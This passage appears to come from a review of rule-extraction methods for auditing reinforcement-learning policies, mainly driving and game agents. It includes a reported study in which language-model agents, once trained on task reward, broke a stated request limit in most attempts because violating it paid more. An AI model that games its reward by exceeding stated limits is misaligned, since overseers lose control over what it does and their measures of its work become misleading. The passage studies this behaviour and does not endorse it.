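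Some gaps in what the rules can express come from the data. The nuScenes map shows where traffic lights are but not their colour, so Montese and colleagues assumed that every light was red. Under this assumption, a car that drives through on green looks the same as one that runs a red light. The data also lacks a ready-made measure of how soon two vehicles would collide. *A Semantic Knowledge Graph Construction Pipeline for Vehicle Intention Prediction in nuScenes* (2026) adds this measure, along with relative motion, because no existing resource included them as explicit properties. Distance alone is a poor substitute because a vehicle 20 metres away could be two seconds from impact, if it is closing at 10 metres per second, or could be driving away and pose no threat.

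Adding predicates leaves fewer records for each description. The eleven predicates allow 122,880 combinations of values, while 830 drives with 40 frames each provide only 33,200 frames. Many of the combinations are impossible, but each new yes-or-no predicate still doubles the total. Montese and colleagues tried several vocabularies and kept the number of states low enough for new observations to match ones already seen.

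### From a log to sentences and back to rules

Hayes and Shah's question-answering method, Autonomous Policy Explanation (APE), describes states with yes-or-no predicates. For the question "When do you brake?", it collects the descriptions of all states in which the agent braked and simplifies them with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which looks for the shortest OR of ANDs that covers exactly those descriptions. The computation grows roughly as 3ⁿ/n for n predicates, which is about 5,900 for ten and 174 million for twenty. Because the cover is exact, APE gives the uninformative answer "always" if the agent has braked at least once under every combination of predicates.

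Terra, Ahmed and colleagues extended this approach in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model translates the user's question into a database query. It does not write the summary.
2. A program converts the numbers in the matching records into levels, such as low, medium and high, and groups similar records into clusters.
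3. In each cluster, it keeps the most frequent descriptions until they make up a chosen share of the records, for example 70%.
4. A feature enters the cluster's condition only if it has the same level in every description kept. A template turns the conditions into text and joins them with OR.

The text for one action might begin "I do this action when interference is below medium and throughput is low". To check the text, the researchers turn each condition back into a rule. The rule's weight is the share of states meeting the condition in which the agent took that action. When rules for several actions apply, the program adds up the weights for each action and picks the action with the highest total. If a state meets one condition for "faster" with weight 0.6 and two for "slower" with weights 0.35 and 0.4, the program predicts "slower", because 0.75 is greater than 0.6. For a state that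 meets no condition, the program uses the nearest condition.

Terra and colleagues tested the method on trained DQN agents for Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, with about 10,000 recorded steps each. They also used a simulator of seven mobile phone base stations serving 10,000 users. An agent in this simulator tilts each antenna up or down by one degree, or leaves it alone, and earns reward for signal strength and quality.

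APE gave no explanation for Cart Pole or Mountain Car because every combination of predicates occurred. For Lunar Lander, it needed 56.9 conditions on average, compared with 24.4 for the new method. The two methods agreed with the agent about equally often, in 42.8% and 41.4% of states respectively. On the antenna task, APE's rules matched the agent better, with an F1-score of 60.2 against 52.4.

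### Where to put the thresholds

An engineer might call a vehicle "close" at 20 metres because the car needs about that distance to stop. A statistician might use the median distance in the log. A program can instead look for the distance at which the agent's behaviour changes. For each feature, Terra and colleagues fit a small decision tree that predicts the action from that feature alone, then use the tree's splits as thresholds.

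The median can fall in a place that means nothing to the agent. If most vehicles in the log are about 30 metres away, the median separates 29 metres from 31, although the car treats both the same. Terra and colleagues compared medians with fitted thresholds, using two levels per feature:

| Task | Action agreement with medians | Action agreement with fitted thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 72.4% | 74.0% |
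| Lunar Lander | 33.8% | 49.0% |
| Mountain Car | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Antenna tilt | 67.1% | 78.2% |

Fitted thresholds did better than hand-set ones in every comparison, but they can lead a careless reader to miss a fault. Suppose the car only brakes when a vehicle is within 8 metres. The program sets the threshold for "close" at 8 metres and produces the simple rule "IF a vehicle is close THEN slower". With the engineer's threshold of 20 metres, the rule would be wrong in many states, and those errors would reveal the late braking. An auditor should fit the threshold to find the distance at which the agent brakes, then compare it with the distance the car needs.

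The same conflict can arise with the antennas. An expert may define high signal quality as more than 13 decibels, the same threshold the reward uses, while the data may separate better at 10. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) make the related point that automatic predicates such as "sugar high" and "sugar low" may themselves need explaining if a decision tree has chosen an arbitrary dividing line.

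Fitting one feature at a time can also miss a threshold that matters only in combination with another feature. If, at high speed, the car brakes inside the intersection as often as it accelerates outside it, speed alone does not predict the action, so the program might not split the speed range at that threshold.

### More levels, longer summaries

Terra and colleagues then varied the number of levels per feature. These are the averages over the four tasks:

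| Levels | F1-score | Action agreement | Number of conditions | Conditions shared by different actions | States without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.1 | 74.7% | 14.8 | 2.9 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 70.4 | 78.5% | 15.7 | 1.3 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 69.9 | 76.8% | 17.6 | 1.2 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 75.1 | 80.2% | 20.3 | 0.8 | 5.0% |
| 6 | 75.1 | 79.8% | 21.3 | 0.6 | 5.5% |
| 7 | 74.3 | 79.4% | 20.6 | 0.3 | 6.7% |

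Going from two levels to six raised the F1-score by 16 points and added 6.5 conditions. Most of the gain came with the third level, which added only one condition. Finer levels also reduced the number of conditions that appeared under more than one action, the same kind of conflict as in the invented log, but they left more states without a rule.

A coarse vocabulary can leave a whole action out of the summary, and an auditor who looks only at overall agreement could miss this. In Mountain Car, which has three actions, the rules with two levels agreed with the agent in 87.9% of states, but their average recall, the share of each action's occurrences that the rules predict, was only 62.7%. Such a low recall would be expected if the rules captured two actions well and almost never predicted the third. With five levels, both figures were 91.6%, a gain of less than four points in agreement but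 about 29 points in recall.

Rules can also match most of the agent's actions and still perform the task poorly. In Cart Pole, two-level rules chose the agent's action in 73.2% of states but earned only 17.4% of the reference score. The reference is the largest absolute score in that environment, and Terra and colleagues do not state whether the network achieved it. If it is the task's maximum of 500 steps, the rules kept the pole up for about 87 steps. Cart Pole has only two actions, so choosing at random would match the agent's action half the time on average, and a few wrong pushes in critical states are enough to drop the pole.

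For the antennas, the rules that agreed with the agent more often performed worse. The network earned 11.08 per episode. Two-level rules with 70.4% agreement earned 10.88, while six-level rules with 80.2% agreement earned 10.10.

### Leaving out what is rare

Keeping all the records in each cluster instead of 70% lowered the average F1-score from 54.4 to 42.6 and action agreement from 67.4% to 63.1%. Terra and colleagues conclude that infrequent records are most likely outliers and that leaving them out is right.

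The drop may also come from how the method builds conditions. In a cluster of 100 braking records, for example, the other vehicle might be close in 99 and far away in one. If the program keeps all 100, the distance no longer has the same level in every record, so the program leaves it out of the condition. The condition then also covers states in which the vehicle is far away and the car accelerates. This lowers the score, but it does not show that the unusual record was an error or unimportant.

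The setting with the best score is therefore risky for an auditor, because it can discard up to 30% of the records in each cluster, and a fault that occurs in one episode out of 200 could easily be among them. The discarded records are worth keeping as a list of cases to check, starting with those in critical zones. The paper suggests inverting the rules to find anomalies, but leaves this for future work. An auditor who already suspects a particular fault can skip the summary and search the database directly, for example for every record in which the car is inside the intersection, a vehicle is crossing nearby and the action is "faster".

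### What single rules miss about sequences

A rule connects one state to one action but doesn't describe what happens next. A car might brake for a crossing vehicle, move off when it has passed, and brake again for the next one. Each rule looks reasonable, but the car could spend a long time in the middle of the intersection. To show such patterns, Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a policy as an *abstract policy graph*. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike. Arrows between nodes show the action and the probability of reaching the next group. If the node "inside the intersection" leads back to itself with probability 0.8 at each one-second step, the car stays there for 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 seconds on average.

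To form the groups, the algorithm first sorts the recorded states by action. It then keeps splitting groups on yes-or-no features, always choosing the feature with the largest importance, which is the absolute value of

(average value without the feature − average value with it) × √(p₀ p₁)

The values are the agent's estimates of its return, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of states without and with the feature. Suppose that, in a group of states where the car accelerates, the average value is 6 with no vehicle crossing and 2 with one. If half the states have a crossing vehicle, the importance is 4 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 2. If only 1% do, it is 4 × √(0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.4. With a stopping limit of 1, which Topin and Veloso used in their test task, the algorithm would split the group only in the first case. In the second, the rare accelerations towards crossing vehicles would stay in the same node as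 the harmless ones. Even frequent dangerous accelerations may stay grouped with harmless ones if the agent's value estimates do not reflect the danger.

The graph also assumes that the next group depends only on the current one. Suppose cars that enter the junction on a clear road always leave it safely, and cars that enter in traffic always have a near miss. If both pass through the same node in equal numbers, the graph gives each a 50% chance of a near miss. In tests on an artificial production task, the predicted actions were always right when the task had no randomness, but with randomness they became less accurate the further ahead they were. The graphs stayed small even as the task grew to about a billion states, though the policies were calculated exactly and were not neural networks.

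*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) adds labels in plain language. The method clusters fewer than 500 recorded steps and chooses a graph size that balances accuracy against the number of nodes. It then labels each node with predicates supplied by the user, such as "the car is moving fast" or "there is a stop sign" for a self-driving car. Hayes and Shah's method uses a predicate only if it holds in every state of a group, so often no predicate qualifies. CAPS accepts a predicate that holds in a large enough share of the states, and joins predicates with "or" where necessary, which can make labels vague. One Cart Pole label, for example, allows the cart to be moving left or right and to be on the left or in the middle.

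Because the clusters do not depend on the predicates, CAPS can separate behaviour that the predicates cannot describe. If no predicate marks the intersection, the accelerations inside it may still form their own node, with the same label as a node in which the car brakes. An auditor who found two such nodes would know that a predicate is missing. The small sample of 500 steps is a bigger problem. If episodes last the full 13 decisions, the sample covers about 38 episodes, and a fault that occurs in one episode out of 200 has only about a 17% chance of appearing in it. CAPS also highlights the tenth of nodes in which the policy most strongly prefers one action, but, like VIPER's weights, this can miss dangers the agent has not learned.

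*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this last weakness by adding estimates of future reward and of the future risk of breaking a safety constraint to each node of the CAPS graph. A separate network learns the risk from recorded violations, so the estimate does not rely on the agent's reward. However, each node shows only the average over its states. If two of a node's 100 states have a risk of 0.9 and the rest 0.01, the node shows about 0.03. The auditor should also ask for the highest risk in each node.

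The graphs were also not very accurate. In a navigation task with obstacles, they predicted the agent's action 63.4% of the time, and 42.8% when an attacker interfered with its actions. For three agents with added safety mechanisms, accuracy was between 31% and 35%.

A graph also makes it possible to calculate how likely a dangerous sequence is. Montese and colleagues define unsafe behaviour as a situation combined with an action, such as driving at medium or high speed towards a pedestrian and not braking. They then add up the probabilities of all paths that lead to it from a given state. They call the total an intention, though it is only a probability calculated from the graph. For example, if a car on a side street has a 20% chance of reaching the point where it is driving towards a pedestrian at such a speed, and then fails to brake half the time, the total is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10%.

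A graph of current states is not enough to describe an agent with memory. If a van disappears behind a parked lorry, an agent that remembers it will brake on what looks like an empty road. An auditor can add a predicate such as "a vehicle was visible in the last two seconds". Koul and colleagues instead extracted the memory states from the network itself. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the resulting diagrams showed cycles in the agent's behaviour, but the states were hard to interpret.

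### When the agent sees images

An agent that receives camera images has no list of vehicles and distances, so the objects in the rules must come from another source, which is easy to provide in a simulator. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) extracted trees for eight Atari games using object coordinates from each game's memory. Trees that tested one coordinate at a time never came close to the networks' scores. When the trees could also test the difference between two coordinates, such as the heights of the player and the ball, those with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks in six games. Driving rules need such relations too, because the gap between two vehicles matters more than the position of either.

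The list of objects may be incomplete. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the player has to surface before the oxygen runs out. If the list leaves out the oxygen bar, the rules can't show why the submarine surfaces. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, an object detector may treat the maze walls as background.

A rule can also refer to an object that the network doesn't respond to. In Pong, the vertical positions of the opponent and the ball are 99.9% correlated, and one of the tree's six tests used the opponent. Recordings of normal play provide little evidence of which one the network responds to. An auditor would have to break the correlation to find out, for example by making the opponent stand still.

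With real cameras, there is no game memory to read objects from, so they come from human labels or from a detector that makes its own mistakes. Even perfect labels describe what is in the scene, not what the network recognised. Suppose the rule "IF a pedestrian is ahead THEN slower" holds in 97% of states, and the car misses the pedestrian in the other 3% because of low sun. Without a predicate for glare, the rules cannot explain those errors. The vocabulary for a camera-based agent should include conditions that affect the image, such as darkness, rain, glare and partly hidden objects.

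## Telling unsafe, anomalous and under-trained behaviour apart

Suppose an auditor finds the rule "IF the car is inside the intersection AND a vehicle is crossing THEN faster". The car may be breaking a safety requirement, simply driving differently from other cars, or under-trained. These possibilities can overlap, but they call for different responses. More training makes sense only if the car is under-trained, and even then it can make the car more dangerous.

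### Three definitions

*Unsafe* behaviour breaks a stated constraint. *SafeAdapt* (2026), a paper on updating policies safely, gives a strict formal definition. Some states are classed as unsafe, such as the holes in *Frozen Lake*, an exercise in which an agent crosses thin ice. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading straight into an unsafe state, and a state is safety-critical if at least one of its actions is unsafe. A policy is safe if it prefers a safe action in every safety-critical state.

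This definition works on a grid but not in traffic. Another driver could swerve at any moment, so almost every action carries some chance of a collision. The definition also covers only the next step. A car travelling at 9 metres per second, 5 metres from a crossing lorry, will probably hit the lorry whatever the agent does, so the mistake was an action taken a second or two earlier, which the definition may count as safe. For the car at the intersection, a constraint needs a time horizon and a tolerated risk, for example at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of a collision within the next three seconds.

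*Anomalous* behaviour departs from a reference, such as human drivers, an earlier version of the agent or other agents with the same training. The term is only useful if the auditor names the reference, and some references are poor. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight agents on Cart Pole that differed only in their random seed, and extracted rules from each using the same vocabulary. On average, two agents shared 56% of the rules found in either. Yet in new states the agents chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, about as often as by chance. Four of the eight reached the maximum score. Similar rules are therefore weak evidence that agents behave alike, and an agent that disagrees with others trained the same way is not necessarily faulty, since such disagreement is also weak evidence.

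Behaviour is *under-trained* if it would still change materially with more of the same training. "Materially" needs a threshold, such as a different action in more than 1% of recorded states, or in any state in a critical zone.

Each can occur without the others:

- **Unsafe only.** The traffic code requires a full stop at a stop sign. A fully trained car rolls through at walking pace, and so do the human drivers the auditor compares it with.
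- **Anomalous only.** A fully trained car lets the first safe gap in traffic pass and always takes the next one. Human drivers take the first, but no constraint forbids waiting.
- **Under-trained only.** A half-trained car brakes for every crossing vehicle within 40 metres, as the cautious drivers in the reference do. It breaks no constraint, but with more training it would learn to use smaller gaps.

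### A constructed example: speeding up in a critical zone

There appears to be no published case of extracted rules exposing an under-trained agent that speeds up in a critical zone. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* reports a fairly close case from Pac-Man. Agents trained with PPO played recklessly and ran into ghosts that could kill them, although they had trained for as many steps as the DQN agents. Eating a capsule makes the ghosts "scared" and harmless for a while. The rules mined from the PPO agents mentioned ghosts about as often as the DQN agents' rules did, but rarely mentioned whether the ghosts were scared.

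This helps explain the collisions, but not why the agents ignored the difference. PPO usually needs more steps than DQN because it discards its data after each update, so the agents may have been under-trained. PPO also has no Q-values, so the rule miner had to select its examples in another way, which may account for part of the difference.

The following rule sets for the car at the intersection are invented. They describe two checkpoints from the same training run.

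| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | IF the car is approaching AND a vehicle is crossing within 30 m THEN slower | IF the car is approaching AND a vehicle is crossing within 12 m THEN slower |
| 2 | IF the car is approaching AND no vehicle is crossing within 30 m THEN faster | IF the car is approaching AND no vehicle is crossing within 12 m THEN faster |
| 3 | IF the car is inside AND a vehicle is crossing ahead within 20 m THEN **faster** | IF the car is inside AND a vehicle is crossing ahead within 20 m THEN slower |
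| 4 | IF the car is inside AND no vehicle is crossing ahead within 20 m THEN idle | IF the car is inside AND no vehicle is crossing ahead within 20 m THEN faster |

Suppose the auditor wrote down two constraints before seeing the rules. Inside the intersection, the car must not accelerate towards a vehicle crossing within 20 metres ahead. On the approach, it must start braking early enough to stop. If the car is travelling at 9 metres per second, decides once a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it may travel 9 metres before it reacts and another 9² ÷ (2 × 5) = 8.1 metres before it stops, so it needs about 17 metres.

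The auditor would flag rule 3 in the early set. The late set no longer has this fault, which shows that the early car was under-trained. But the auditor would also have to flag rules 1 and 2 in the late set, because the car now starts braking at 12 metres and no longer leaves enough room to be sure of stopping. An auditor who checked only whether the original fault had gone would miss this new one and approve the car.

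The early rules alone could not have shown that the car was under-trained, because a fully trained car with a badly chosen reward might also follow rule 3. An auditor needs rules from several checkpoints and a way to measure how much they differ.

### Inductive logic programming

Veronese and colleagues extract rules by *inductive logic programming*, which searches for logical rules that account for a set of examples. The rules can contain variables, so one rule can cover any vehicle crossing nearby, whereas a decision tree over the 105 raw inputs would need separate questions for each vehicle.

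The method works as follows:

1. A program translates each recorded state into facts, such as "vehicle 3 is crossing" and "vehicle 3 is closer than 20 metres".
2. Each record becomes an example. Given these facts, the rules should produce the action the agent took and neither of the other two.
3. The researchers define which rules are allowed, by listing the predicates and the comparisons with numbers that may appear in the IF part.
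4. A program called ILASP searches the allowed rules for the shortest set that satisfies the examples.

Extracting rules takes much less time than training an agent. In an earlier driving experiment, reported in *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values* (Veronese, Meli and colleagues, 2023), learning the rules took about five seconds and training the agent took about three hours. *Online inductive learning from answer sets for efficient reinforcement learning exploration* (Veronese, Meli and Farinelli, 2025) relearned the rules after every batch of training experience. An auditor with the saved checkpoints therefore has time to extract rules from many of them.

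### Measuring change between checkpoints

The *activation rate* of an action is the same as its recall:

α(a) = (steps where the agent took a and the rules predict a) ÷ (steps where the agent took a)

If the car accelerated 50 times and the rules predict 40 of these accelerations, the rate for "faster" is 80%. The formula does not count false predictions, so a rule that always predicts "faster" would score 100% for that action. An auditor should therefore also check how often the predictions of each action are right. For a whole rule set, Veronese and colleagues add up the rates for each action. This sum can exceed 100%, so it is not the same as action agreement.

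The *syntactic distance* compares the wording of two rule sets, H₁ and H₂. If B₁ and B₂ are their IF parts for action a, then

λ(a) = 1 − (number of IF parts in both B₁ and B₂) ÷ (number of IF parts in B₁ or B₂)

and the overall distance is the average over all actions. The *semantic distance* compares what the rules predict in the same situation c. If A₁ and A₂ are the sets of actions they predict there, then

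δ(c) = 1 − (number of actions in both A₁ and A₂) ÷ (number of actions in A₁ or A₂)

averaged over many situations. Both distances run from 0 for identical to 1 for nothing in common.

In the constructed example, no action has the same IF part in both checkpoints, so the syntactic distance is 1. It would still be 1 if the only change to every rule were from 30 metres to 29. For the semantic distance, take 100 recorded situations:

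| Situation | Number | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching, nearest crossing vehicle within 12 m | 10 | slower | slower |
| Approaching, nearest crossing vehicle at 12 to 30 m | 20 | slower | faster |
| Approaching, none within 30 m | 40 | faster | faster |
| Inside, vehicle crossing ahead within 20 m | 5 | faster | slower |
| Inside, none crossing ahead within 20 m | 25 | idle | faster |

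The predictions differ in 50 of the 100 situations, so the semantic distance is 0.5. This average gives every change equal weight, although 5 remove a danger, 20 create one and 25 only save time. An auditor should calculate the distance separately for each critical zone.

For the intersection, Veronese and colleagues learned a new rule set for every 100 training episodes and compared each with the final one. Both distances shrank slowly, the semantic one more steadily, so late changes affected the wording of the rules more than their predictions. The activation rate was high for "slower" and "faster" but lower for "idle". The researchers explain that the car chooses "idle" in very different situations, since it can mean holding a low speed or a high one. Their predicates use only positions and therefore cannot express speed, so the low rate may reflect a gap in the vocabulary rather than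 unfinished learning. (The paper says the rules come from a DQN agent, but the captions attribute the curves to a simpler agent that stores its values in a table.)

The distance to the final checkpoint is always zero at the end of the run, even if the agent is still learning. To find out whether an agent is under-trained, an auditor should continue training and compare the last delivered checkpoint with a later one. The rule learner also causes some variation. Extracting rules twice from the same checkpoint, with different recordings, shows how large a distance can arise without further training.

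### Warehouse robots and a guarded landmark

The researchers also tested the measures on the two multi-agent simulations. In the warehouse, two robots on an 11-by-10 grid bring requested shelves to a delivery point. Each sees only the cells up to three steps away and can go forward, turn left, turn right, or load and unload. The pair earns 1 point per delivery. After 30 million training steps, one of the rules for a robot was

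IF it is carrying nothing AND a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north THEN forward.

The researchers consider this sensible because the robot then reaches the shelf. But no predicate specifies which way the robot is facing. Unless "north" means straight ahead, the rule could send the robot away from the shelf.

The activation rate of the whole rule set rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. Nearly all the increase came from loading, while the rates for movement stayed roughly flat. Veronese and colleagues suggest that movements are harder to describe because different movements can have the same result, such as turning left three times or right once. The missing direction may be another reason. The flat rates therefore don't show that the robots moved badly or that their movement had stopped improving.

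In the second simulation, the two defenders know which of two landmarks is the target, but the third agent, the adversary, does not. Early in training, the activation rate showed a strong bias towards moving right, which faded by the end. A bias like this in a summary might indicate under-training. The adversary's rates for moving up and down fell to zero, but this was harmless. The landmarks often lay almost side by side, so the adversary rarely made those moves any more. An auditor should check how often the agent took an action before interpreting a low rate.

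The two defenders' rules ended up differing from each other almost as much as a defender's rules differed from the adversary's. The researchers think the defenders had divided the work, for example by each covering one landmark. Each would look anomalous if the auditor used the other as the reference, yet both were doing their job. In the warehouse, the robots' predictions grew more alike with training, but the wording of their rules did not.

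### One decision followed through training

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, examine how far the state behind a single decision can change before the agent acts differently. Starting from that state, their program changes one feature by one step, queries the agent, and continues outwards for as long as the action stays the same. These states form the *robustness region*. The program also records the smallest changes that lead to a different action. Querying the agent directly avoids the errors of a surrogate, but an exact search needs states made of separate features with discrete values.

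Elashkin and Grumberg applied this to a DQN agent that drives a taxi on a small grid with 500 possible states, at the start, halfway point and end of training:

| Situation | Untrained | Halfway | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger at the taxi's position | north, into a wall; region of 9 states | pick up; 3 states | pick up; 3 states |
| Passenger waiting elsewhere | not reported | north, the wrong way; 1 state | south, the right way; 125 states |

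Picking up a passenger is right in only one place, so a small region is a sign of skill. The three states differ only in the destination, which doesn't matter for the pickup. For driving, a large region is the sign of skill. The trained agent kept driving south in a quarter of all states, while the halfway agent's choice changed with every small change to the situation. The halfway agent had therefore learned to pick up passengers but was still under-trained in driving, which a single label for the whole agent would hide.

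Small regions can also remain after training. In another grid task, the region in which a PPO agent chose to go forward contained only two states. Moving the agent up one cell made it turn right instead. Whether such sensitivity is a fault depends on the action, so the size of the region cannot replace a constraint.

### When more training makes it worse

The early car in the constructed example improved in one respect and got worse in another. Something similar happened in a real training run that Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, describe. Their PPO agent drove on a simulated four-lane highway with fifty other vehicles. At each step it received

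r = −1 for a collision + 0.4 × speed score + 0.1 × lane score

where the speed score rises from 0 at 20 metres per second to 1 at 30, and the lane score from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost. In the first million steps, the agent learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps it had reached 0.85. From then on, the agent learned to speed up and had more collisions, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties.

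A rough calculation shows how strongly this reward favours speed. In a 40-step episode that ends early if the car crashes, a slow car that stays in the right lane and never crashes earns 0.1 per step, or 4 in total. A fast car earns 0.5 per step, so even if it crashes after 20 steps in every episode, it earns 20 × 0.5 − 1 = 9 per episode, more than twice as much.

At four million steps, the agent was under-trained by definition, since its behaviour was about to change, but it was also safer than it later became. To follow such a change, Rachum and colleagues picked six states in which going left, right or faster had led to a collision two steps later, and tracked the average probability of those actions over training. They did not extract rules, but an auditor can do the same with the states behind a suspicious rule. The chosen states should be ones that all the checkpoints can reach, because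 a policy may act arbitrarily in states it never visits.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, found a much larger effect in language-model agents. In one experiment, they had to complete computing jobs with a limited allowance of external requests. The instructions stated the limit, but nothing prevented the agents from exceeding it, and doing so earned more reward. Shen compared the original model with two trained versions, in 48 attempts each:

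| Measure | Base model | Trained on task reward | Trained with a penalty for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Committed a violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Average amount of work done (1 = all of it) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

All three versions completed the minimum task in every attempt, and the one trained on task reward did the most work, so anyone who measured only the work would have called the training a success. Violations became common even when the reward conflicted with the limits in only a quarter of the training data. In that case, 18.8% of attempts contained a profitable violation at an intermediate stage of training, and 97.9% did after further training.

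The penalty took 1 point off the reward for any attempt with a violation. In theory, a penalty makes compliance the best strategy only if it exceeds the most that a violation can add to the reward. A penalty also works better when it is applied from the start of training. When Shen added it to a model that had already learned the violations, it removed only some of them.

### Finding the cause behind a suspicious rule

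Different training faults can produce the same behaviour. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark, not yet run, in which a coding agent has to repair deliberately broken RL agents. One task is a grid with large treasures worth 10 points and small ones worth 1. The paper lists four faults that should make the RL agent settle for small treasures: cutting the large reward to 1.5, clipping rewards so that all treasures look alike, adding a penalty for each step, and lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3.

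With a discount factor of 0.3, a small treasure one step away is worth 0.3, and a large one three steps away is worth 10 × 0.3³ = 0.27. Taking the small one is therefore optimal under this discount factor, and further training would not change that. All four faults could produce the same extracted rule, such as "IF a small treasure is near THEN go to it".

The cause may also lie outside training. The planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, and a cooling agent that trained in summer but has to work in winter. If the car's sensor overstates distances by 5 metres, the car brakes 5 metres too late. Only rules based on the true positions would show the late braking, because the car's behaviour would look normal relative to the sensor readings.

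A suspicious rule can come from the extraction process rather than the policy. During training, agents often take random actions to explore. If the car does so in 10% of steps and picks among its three actions with equal probability, it will accelerate about 20 times in 600 states where its policy is to brake. A detailed rule learner might turn some of these into a rule. Liu found this kind of effect in Acrobot, where a two-part pendulum has to swing up. A policy that combined the rules of several agents and always followed the most reliable rule did worse than choosing among the rules at random. The rules had been learned from actions sampled during training. When Liu relearned them from the actions the agents prefer, the combined policy did better than random choice.

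A rule can also be accurate and still raise a false alarm. In the 2023 driving experiment, a small simulated car had to reach a goal without hitting two pedestrians. One rule was

IF the goal is less than two cells away AND a pedestrian is in the same direction, at least one cell away THEN move slowly towards the goal.

Veronese and colleagues acknowledge that this looks critical, because the pedestrian could be standing on the goal. But pedestrians cannot reach the goal in this simulation, and the researchers conclude that the rules reflect an agent that puts pedestrians first. Yet the agent hit pedestrians about 77 times per 1,000 simulations. The rules covered only about 70% of the examples, so the collisions may have come from behaviour the rules left out.

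A suspicious rule therefore tells an auditor where to look, but not what caused the behaviour. A few checks can narrow it down:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact of extraction | Query the network without exploration in the states behind the rule | It usually takes a different action |
| Harmless rule | Find out whether the dangerous case can occur in the environment | It cannot |
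| Too little training | Continue the same training and query the same states again | The action changes |
| Badly set reward | Restart the simulation from these states, try each action and compare the returns | The dangerous action earns more |

The last two checks are used together. Suppose that, inside the intersection, braking earns the early car an average return of 4 and accelerating earns it 1. The reward already favours braking, so more training could help. Now suppose that the late car earns 5.955 by accelerating at 15 metres and 5 by braking, like the two cars compared at the beginning. More training will probably reinforce the fault, and the developer has to change the reward. If braking earns more but the car keeps accelerating however long training continues, it is no longer under-trained in the sense defined here, and the developer may have to make it explore more or restart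 training.

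## Using extracted rules to test the policy

The checks described so far start from a rule that looks wrong, but a rule that looks right can also lead an auditor to a fault. If a summary shows that the car brakes for vehicles crossing from the left, the car should presumably also brake for vehicles crossing from the right, and the auditor can test whether the policy does this. The auditor can also make the agent fail many times and learn rules that describe when it fails.

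### Metamorphic relations

A test normally compares an output with the right answer, but in dense traffic the best action may be unknown. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes *metamorphic testing*, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998 for testing programs without knowing the right answer. The tester only specifies a *metamorphic relation*, which is how the output should change when the input changes in a certain way. For example, a tester who does not know the factorial of 20 still knows that the factorial of 21 must be 21 times as large. If a program's two answers do not differ by that factor, at least one of them is wrong.

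In an example from *Gimitest*, an agent that lands a spaceship should use more thrust if gravity increases. Many such relations are symmetries. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) explains that many systems should behave the same when observed from different perspectives.

A policy can satisfy a relation and still be dangerous. For example, a car that accelerates towards every crossing vehicle satisfies the relation that it should treat left and right alike. *Gimitest* also warns that many relations reveal few faults because they concern trivial properties or are too lenient.

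### LEGIBLE: enforcing rules to find weaknesses

Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues combine extracted rules with metamorphic relations in a method called LEGIBLE, which they present in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*. It has four steps:

1. **Mine rules.** The researchers record 600 episodes and learn two kinds of rule for each action. A positive rule describes when the agent takes the action, and a negative rule describes when it avoids it. For negative rules, the learner looks for what distinguishes states in which the action has the lowest Q-value from states in which the agent takes it.
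2. **Generalise them.** A program applies the metamorphic relations to each rule. In an example from the talk *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning* by Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci (2026), the rule "IF there is food to the south THEN go south" also yields the rules "IF there is food to the east THEN go east" and "IF there is food to the west THEN go west".
3. **Enforce them.** The agent runs again under the control of one such group of rules. If the positive rules that apply all name the same action, the agent has to take it. Otherwise, the program blocks the actions that negative rules forbid, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.
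4. **Compare returns.** If the average return is significantly higher than without the rules, the researchers count this as a weakness in the policy.

The reason for the last step is that the agent made a good decision in one situation but had not learned to make it in related ones. In two Pac-Man levels, for example, one mined rule was not to go north if there is a wall to the north and no food in that direction. Walking into a wall wastes a step and lowers the score by 1 point. Enforcing the same rule for all four directions raised the return. In the larger level, the agent had learned versions for other directions, but with extra conditions.

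The researchers extracted rules with RIPPER, a standard rule-learning algorithm that they modified to favour inputs that matter to the agent's decisions. They found these inputs with LIME, a tool that varies the inputs around a state and measures how the output changes. They kept only rules that were right at least 90% of the time and applied in at least 1% of states, so these rules also leave out rare behaviour.

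### What the experiments found

The researchers trained five DQN agents for each of six Pac-Man levels and five highway-env driving tasks, including the intersection. Pac-Man earns 10 points for a pellet, 200 for eating a scared ghost and 500 for finishing the level, and loses 500 for running into a dangerous ghost. The Pac-Man relations rotate everything by 90 degrees. The driving relations transfer a rule about one vehicle to the others and swap left and right lane changes.

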